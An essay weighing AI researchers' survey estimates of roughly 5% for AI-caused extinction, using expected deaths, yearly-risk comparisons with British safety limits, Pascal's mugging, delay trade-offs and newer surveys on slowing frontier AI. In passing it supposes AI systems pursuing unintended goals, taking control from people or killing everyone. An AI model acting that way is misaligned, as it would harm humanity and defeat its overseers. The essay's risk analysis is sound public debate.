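Opinions, like arguments, can be counted twice. Lewis imagines that Beatrice privately thinks 40% but reports 60% after hearing Adam's 80%. A third person, Charlie, who privately thinks 40%, then averages 80%, 60% and 40% and gets 60%. The three private opinions average 53%, and Charlie's figure is higher because it counts Adam's opinion one and a half times. Lewis recommends keeping two numbers, one for how things look to oneself and one that takes everybody else into account, and telling other people the first. AI Impacts asked only what probability respondents put on the outcome, so some may have given the first number and others the second.

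Keeping both numbers also means that people could still make discoveries if everyone deferred. A researcher can spend years on an unpopular theory of AI risk, argue for it in public, and still bet according to the consensus.

No respondent to any of the four surveys had seen the events after December 2024, so, as in the case of the seeded clouds, the reader should ask what the researchers would say if they knew about them. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' forecast date for HLMI moved much closer, but their mean answer to the general extinction question rose by only half a percentage point. A reader who triples her odds because AI has started to prove theorems is probably reacting far more strongly than they would. She may be right if they respond too little to news, but she is then trusting her own judgment over theirs, and should give it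 the weight that her record supports.

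## Whether a credence of about five percent calls for serious concern

A reader who gives the researchers most of the weight ends up between roughly 2% and 10%, depending on where she started, and 5% is a fair figure to work with. The number alone doesn't tell her how worried to be. People ignore a 5% chance of rain, but they leave a building over a 5% chance of a gas leak. To get from the survey to concern she needs an argument, which has four premises when written out in full:

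1. The probability that AI causes an extinction-level outcome is about 5%.
2. Such an outcome would be an extreme loss.
3. A risk of that size and severity deserves serious attention if people can reduce it.
4. People can reduce this one.

The conclusion is that the risk deserves serious attention, meaning that governments, companies and donors should spend substantial money and political effort on it, as they do on pandemics and nuclear accidents. It doesn't follow that anyone should stop building AI. Most public debate is about the first premise. People often leave the fourth unstated, although the conclusion depends on it just as much.

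### Expected deaths

Expected deaths are the number of people an event would kill, multiplied by its probability. With 8.2 billion people alive today, a five percent chance of extinction amounts to 410 million expected deaths, about five times the death toll of the Second World War. Either everybody dies in this way or nobody does, so the figure is only useful for comparing this risk with others.

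It also assumes that the whole 5% is extinction, as people who quote the surveys often do. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts the researchers' median at roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if people keep building it. But the researchers' answers also cover outcomes that people survive, and AI Impacts did not tell respondents to assume that development continues.

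In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction alone by 2100 was 3%, which gives 246 million expected deaths. If extinction makes up only a fifth of the 5%, expected deaths are 82 million. The rest of the 5% covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. How bad that would be depends on what replaces human control, and a few specialists think it might be tolerable. The second premise still easily holds, since 82 million expected deaths would also be an extreme loss.

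### The risk per year

Safety regulators usually work with yearly risks. If the chance of catastrophe is the same each year and adds up to 5% over a century, the yearly chance r satisfies

(1 − r)¹⁰⁰ = 0.95,

so r is about 0.051%, or 1 in 1,950. If the outcome is literal extinction, that is also each person's yearly chance of dying from it. It is about twenty times the average British resident's chance of dying on the roads.

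The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, set out limits for such risks in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It generally treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk in the wider interest of society. The regulator considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these levels, whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

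A yearly risk of 1 in 1,950 is about five times the limit for the public but only about half the limit for workers. The public limit seems right here, because workers choose their jobs and get paid for them, while most of the world's population has no say in how companies develop AI. The regulator also limits the risk of accidents that kill fifty or more people at once to 1 in 5,000 a year. A 5% risk over a century exceeds that limit too, and extinction would kill billions of people.

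This comparison has a weakness, because the regulator wrote its limits for chemical plants and railways, where engineers can estimate how often a valve or signal fails. No inspector would accept the median answer to a survey as a safety assessment. The comparison still shows how society treats risks of this size when it believes the numbers.

The risk is also unlikely to be the same every year. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. That is at least 1 in 95 a year, about twenty times the yearly risk implied by 5% over a century. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes people who are worried about even shorter periods, including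 Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself, he sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government.

Mother Jones adds that even in this circle most people expect such dangers to be a few years away, not months. Part of the alarm comes from a report published on 5 November 2026 by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities. METR concluded that development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly thanks to AI. Outsiders can't check this finding, the one that matters most for the short horizons, because Anthropic withheld the most important evidence as proprietary.

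If the whole 5% risk falls within the next ten years, the yearly risk is 1 in 195. If most of it falls after 2060, the present yearly risk is far below 1 in 1,950. The case for concern is the same either way because the total is the same, but the second case leaves more time to act.

### How far the credence could fall

Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on a programme that removes a thousandth of the risk of extinction, whatever that risk is. Both numbers are invented. At a credence of 5%, the programme lowers the probability of extinction by 0.005 percentage points and saves 410,000 lives in expectation, at about $24,000 each. If the researchers' answers are ten times too high, each life costs about $240,000, and if they are a hundred times too high, about $2.4 million. Even the higher figure is below the $13 million or so at which the US Department of Transportation values a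 prevented death when it judges safety rules.

| Credence over a century | Expected deaths if all of it is extinction | Yearly risk | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 410 million | 1 in 1,950 | $24,000 |
| 1% | 82 million | 1 in 9,950 | $122,000 |
| 0.1% | 8.2 million | 1 in 100,000 | $1.2 million |
| 0.001% | 82,000 | 1 in 10 million | $122 million |

At a credence of 1%, the yearly risk is almost equal to the British limit for the public. At 0.1%, it is in the range where whoever creates a risk must reduce it if practicable, and the imaginary programme still costs far less than road safety standards would justify. At 0.001%, the yearly risk is in the broadly acceptable range, and the programme costs about nine times what those standards would justify. The programme stops being worthwhile at a credence of roughly 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000.

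The first premise can therefore be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. The 0.38% that superforecasters gave for extinction by 2100 would also support the programme. Someone who rejects it only because the risk is too low has to be confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, which is a strong claim when specialists disagree so much.

The break-even credence depends, however, on how effective the programme is assumed to be. If it removes only a ten-thousandth of the risk, it is worthwhile at a credence of about 0.1% or more. If it removes only a millionth, the threshold rises to about 10%, and a reader at 5% should reject it.

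### Very small probabilities and very large stakes

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) states that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before we can safely ignore it. This is the principle behind the third premise. Price was responding to commentators on AI who had neglected it.

Applied to accidents of any size, the rule leads to absurd demands. The British limit for an accident that kills fifty people allows an average of one death per hundred years. For an accident that kills 8.2 billion, the same average would forbid any yearly risk above 1 in 820 billion. Probably no biological laboratory could prove that it meets that standard.

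Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's telling, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal thinks there is only a tiny chance that the mugger will keep his word. The mugger then raises the reward until, multiplied by that chance, it is worth more than the wallet. If Pascal always follows expected value, anyone can take his wallet by promising a large enough reward.

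Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should treat probabilities below some threshold as zero, however large the stake. He thinks each person may choose their own threshold, within reason, and sets his at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed a much higher threshold, 1 in 10,000, because he estimated that a healthy 56-year-old man has that chance of dying within the next day and doesn't worry about it.

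A credence of 5% is 500 times Buffon's threshold. A 5% risk would matter even if the stakes were ordinary, which is the clearest difference from the mugging. A 5% chance of an explosion that kills a thousand people would be enough to close a factory, whereas nobody would give up a wallet for a minute chance of a modest reward. Monton's method therefore doesn't affect the argument at 5%, 1% or 0.1%. At 0.001%, Buffon would ignore the risk, but Monton would not, since the probability is twenty billion times his threshold.

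Anyone who discounts small probabilities also has to choose the period over which to measure them. A 5% risk over a century is about 1 in 710,000 a day, far below Buffon's threshold. Someone who judged each day's risk separately would dismiss it every day for a century and still face the full 5%. It makes more sense to measure the risk over the whole period that a decision affects.

Discounting tiny probabilities is a stronger objection to acting alone. If a reader thinks her donation has a 1 in 100 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe, Buffon would advise her not to give. But if every donor reasoned this way, they would withhold donations that together might have a real chance of success. A government programme that removed a tenth of a 5% risk would have a 1 in 200 chance of making the difference, which no reasonable threshold excludes. Someone who accepts such discounting could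 therefore think it pointless to act alone and still vote for the programme.

### Acting on a soft figure

These numbers are unreliable, but that is not a reason to replace them with zero when making important decisions. Like the skier with two mountain guides, a reader who can't tell whether the right figure is 5% or 0.01% should act on the average, about 2.5%. BreezyScroll quotes Grace making a related point, that the telling part is the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk".

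*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises a harder version of the objection, about governments. A state that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can accept, and a citizen who finds the researchers' guesses worthless has not received one. This seems right about bans and licences but less convincing about research money, because governments already fund preparations for pandemics and asteroid impacts without asking everyone to agree on the odds. The objection also doesn't apply to private concern, because readers don't have to justify their own worry to anybody.

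### Whether anyone can reduce the risk

The fourth premise would be false if nothing people did could change the risk of a catastrophe. Nobody has measured how much any precaution lowers that risk, so this is probably the argument's least certain step.

The optimists whom the Los Angeles Times describes unintentionally give some support to the case for serious concern. They point out that most predicted disasters, from nuclear power to the Y2K computer bug, never happened, because people, governments and companies adjusted and fixed problems as they emerged. If so, effort prevented those disasters, as when programmers spent years correcting dates in old software before the year 2000. Someone who expects AI to go well for the same reason is counting on people to take the danger seriously.

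The researchers' answers are mixed. In 2023 AI Impacts showed some respondents a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Grace and colleagues report that 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. This may be because progress on hard problems can be slow, or because many respondents expected HLMI to be decades away and some thought the work could wait. The second reason is weaker now that the forecast dates have moved closer.

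Others accept that AI is dangerous but worry more about the people who control or misuse it than about extinction. When a group of technologists signed a 2023 statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, answered that the history of technology shows the greatest risks come from the people who control it. In the TVW debate, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, similarly names capture and centralized control of AI as the biggest danger. Researchers often share these concerns. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, nearly a quarter of the 3,718 answers analysed, all to an open question about what worries researchers most, mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

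Misuse by people could also cause extinction, and the general question covers it, so this is only partly an objection. It matters more when choosing a remedy. If a government tried to prevent a machine takeover by licensing only three companies to build advanced AI, it would add to the danger LeCun has in mind. Funding research on making AI systems easier to understand, or better defences against engineered diseases, doesn't have this drawback.

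### Benefits and the cost of delay

In 2023, 68% of the researchers who supplied the 5% figure also thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones. It might seem selective to take their concern about extinction seriously but ignore their optimism.

The hope of benefits from AI doesn't weaken the case for most precautions. A person looking forward to a trip still wears a seat belt, and a better destination gives her more reason to arrive safely. The benefits count against a precaution only to the extent that it delays or prevents them, as a slowdown in AI development would.

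About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would halve that number by curing diseases. Each year of delay would then mean 30 million more deaths, or 0.37% of the world's population. By this measure, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.37 percentage points, which is about a fourteenth of a 5% risk. Whether a year would achieve that depends on how people used it. The calculation leaves out future generations, and a reader who cares about them as much as present ones will accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction.

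The same calculations show when the exact credence matters. Readers with credences of 2% and 17% can both support the $10 billion programme, because it costs $61,000 per life at 2% and $7,000 at 17%, both far below $13 million. Now suppose that a year's delay would remove a tenth of the risk but lose 30 million lives. At 2% it would save 16 million lives in expectation, so the first reader should oppose it. At 17% it would save 139 million, so the second should support it. The break-even credence is 3.7%, which is close to the modest reader's own. She can be confident about cheap precautions, but her opinion on a slowdown could depend on whether she uses the median or the mean.

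### A mathematician who had avoided the question

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026), a mathematician and Fields medallist, describes how he came to take the subject seriously as a non-specialist. Jacob Tsimerman won the Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. When he founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, he invited Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers says he accepted because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be, and the stakes are high enough that he wants as many people as possible to think about it.

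He admits he hadn't thought about it earlier because he feared what he might conclude. He wondered whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for the same reason, having heard that nobody could read it and keep eating meat.

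Readers who start from a low private credence could ask themselves whether something similar is going on. A low figure is convenient, because it asks nothing of the person who holds it. That doesn't make it wrong, but it is a reason to give it less weight against the researchers' figure. (People who work on AI safety have the opposite incentive, since a high figure makes their work more important.)

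Gowers sorts the arguments into layers. The first is what occurs to people when they start thinking about the issue, the second is the standard rejoinders, the third is the replies to those, and so on. He admits that until recently his own objections were in the first layer. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, in which he mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants to want to kill us. A common rejoinder is that a chess program beats its opponent without wanting anything in the human sense. That may not settle the matter, but anyone who relies on Gowers's old argument needs an answer to it.

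This gives the modest reader a practical test. If her reasons for a very low credence are ones that occur to most people in the first five minutes, the researchers have presumably heard them too, and she has no grounds for thinking she knows better. *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* is another outsider's attempt, with a calmer result. It first argues that AI researchers have a history of exaggerated predictions, such as Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's claim in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer did beat the world champion in 1997, almost three decades later than they predicted. Because they were wrong only about the date, the example offers little reassurance to someone worried about whether extinction will happen at all.

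Gowers also writes that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.9%. If he means a thousandth of the existing risk, as in the imaginary programme above, the number is 410,000 at a credence of 5% and is proportional to the credence. To reach the larger figure, a small institute would have to remove a fiftieth of a 5% risk, which is a lot. Even at the smaller figure, the effort is plainly worth some mathematicians' time.

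He read more about AI and accepted a seat on a panel because many intelligent people disagreed with him and he had thought far less about AI than about climate change. He did this without adopting anyone's probability. Such steps suit a person whose credence might easily double or halve once she knows more, because they take little effort and help her decide whether to take more demanding ones.

### Deferring about what to do

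A reader who takes her probability from AI researchers may wonder whether to adopt their recommendations too. They agreed most about research, with 70% saying in 2023 that society should prioritize AI safety research more than it does. Asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower than the current speed, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. About three times as many chose much faster as chose much slower. In another survey of researchers, covered by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% favoured pushing ahead.

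Researchers' recommendations don't follow simply from their probabilities. In December 2024, 51% of respondents gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance, but only 34% chose a slower pace. If the people who answered the two questions are alike, at least one researcher in six thinks the chance is 10% or more and still doesn't want progress to slow down. They may believe that the benefits are worth the danger, or that slowing down wouldn't help. Others find a risk that high intolerable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also puts it at 10% or more, and the Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes him calling the number "ridiculously high".

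Whether a 10% risk is tolerable is a question of value, and a computer science degree gives nobody special authority on it. Researchers know which technical work is promising, but that doesn't make them experts on treaties or regulation. Their careers also depend on AI, which might make them too relaxed about its pace and too keen on funding for research of any kind.

More than half of the 2023 respondents also thought that other people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, to a large extent (44%) or almost entirely (11%). They can think this and still give catastrophe a 5% chance if they believe the public worries about the wrong things. So the modest reader shouldn't cite the 5% as support for whatever scenario frightens her most.

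Deferring to the 70% is fairly safe because their recommendation is inexpensive, lies within their competence, and makes sense at nearly every credence in the table. There is no majority to defer to on pace. AI Impacts also asked respondents to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. In practice, a slowdown might bind only some companies or countries, so even a clear majority for a slower pace would not have endorsed any actual policy.

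### The survey reported in November 2026

Sandle's report of 7 November 2026 that more than half of AI researchers want to slow or stop the most advanced systems seems to contradict this. Its source is very probably a survey of 103 researchers that Cybernews, an online publication, conducted between 1 and 9 October. According to Playtech's Romanian report on the survey, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2% favoured slowing the development of frontier systems, 15.7% a temporary pause and 25.5% keeping the current pace. The first two add up to 54.9%, which matches Sandle's "more than half".

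The percentages correspond to 40, 16 and 26 people out of 102, so the headline is based on 56 answers. Even if the 102 were a random sample of the field, the true share could easily be between 45% and 65%. Participants had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints, which is a looser criterion than publication in one of AI Impacts' six venues. "Stopping" is also a strong word for what the 15.7% wanted, which was a temporary suspension.

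The gap between 55% here and 34% in December 2024 can't measure a change of opinion, because Cybernews drew a different sample, asked about frontier systems instead of AI in general, and offered a pause as an option.

The Cybernews respondents resemble AI Impacts' on other points. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or higher, while nearly half expected AI's overall effect to be positive. Asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% named misuse by people, 28.2% named structural effects such as concentrated power, and only 20.4% named AI systems that pursue goals their designers didn't intend.

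*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of companies that build frontier AI systems, makes a more specific request. It asks the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The signatories want the means to slow down, which the world now lacks, and leave open whether to use them, although the Los Angeles Times describes the statement as urging a global slowdown. They chose to sign, so their number is weak evidence of what their colleagues think. But for a reader whose credence is near the break-even point for delay, the request is easier to support than a slowdown, because the tools would be useful if her figure rose to 20% and would have cost little if it fell to 1%.
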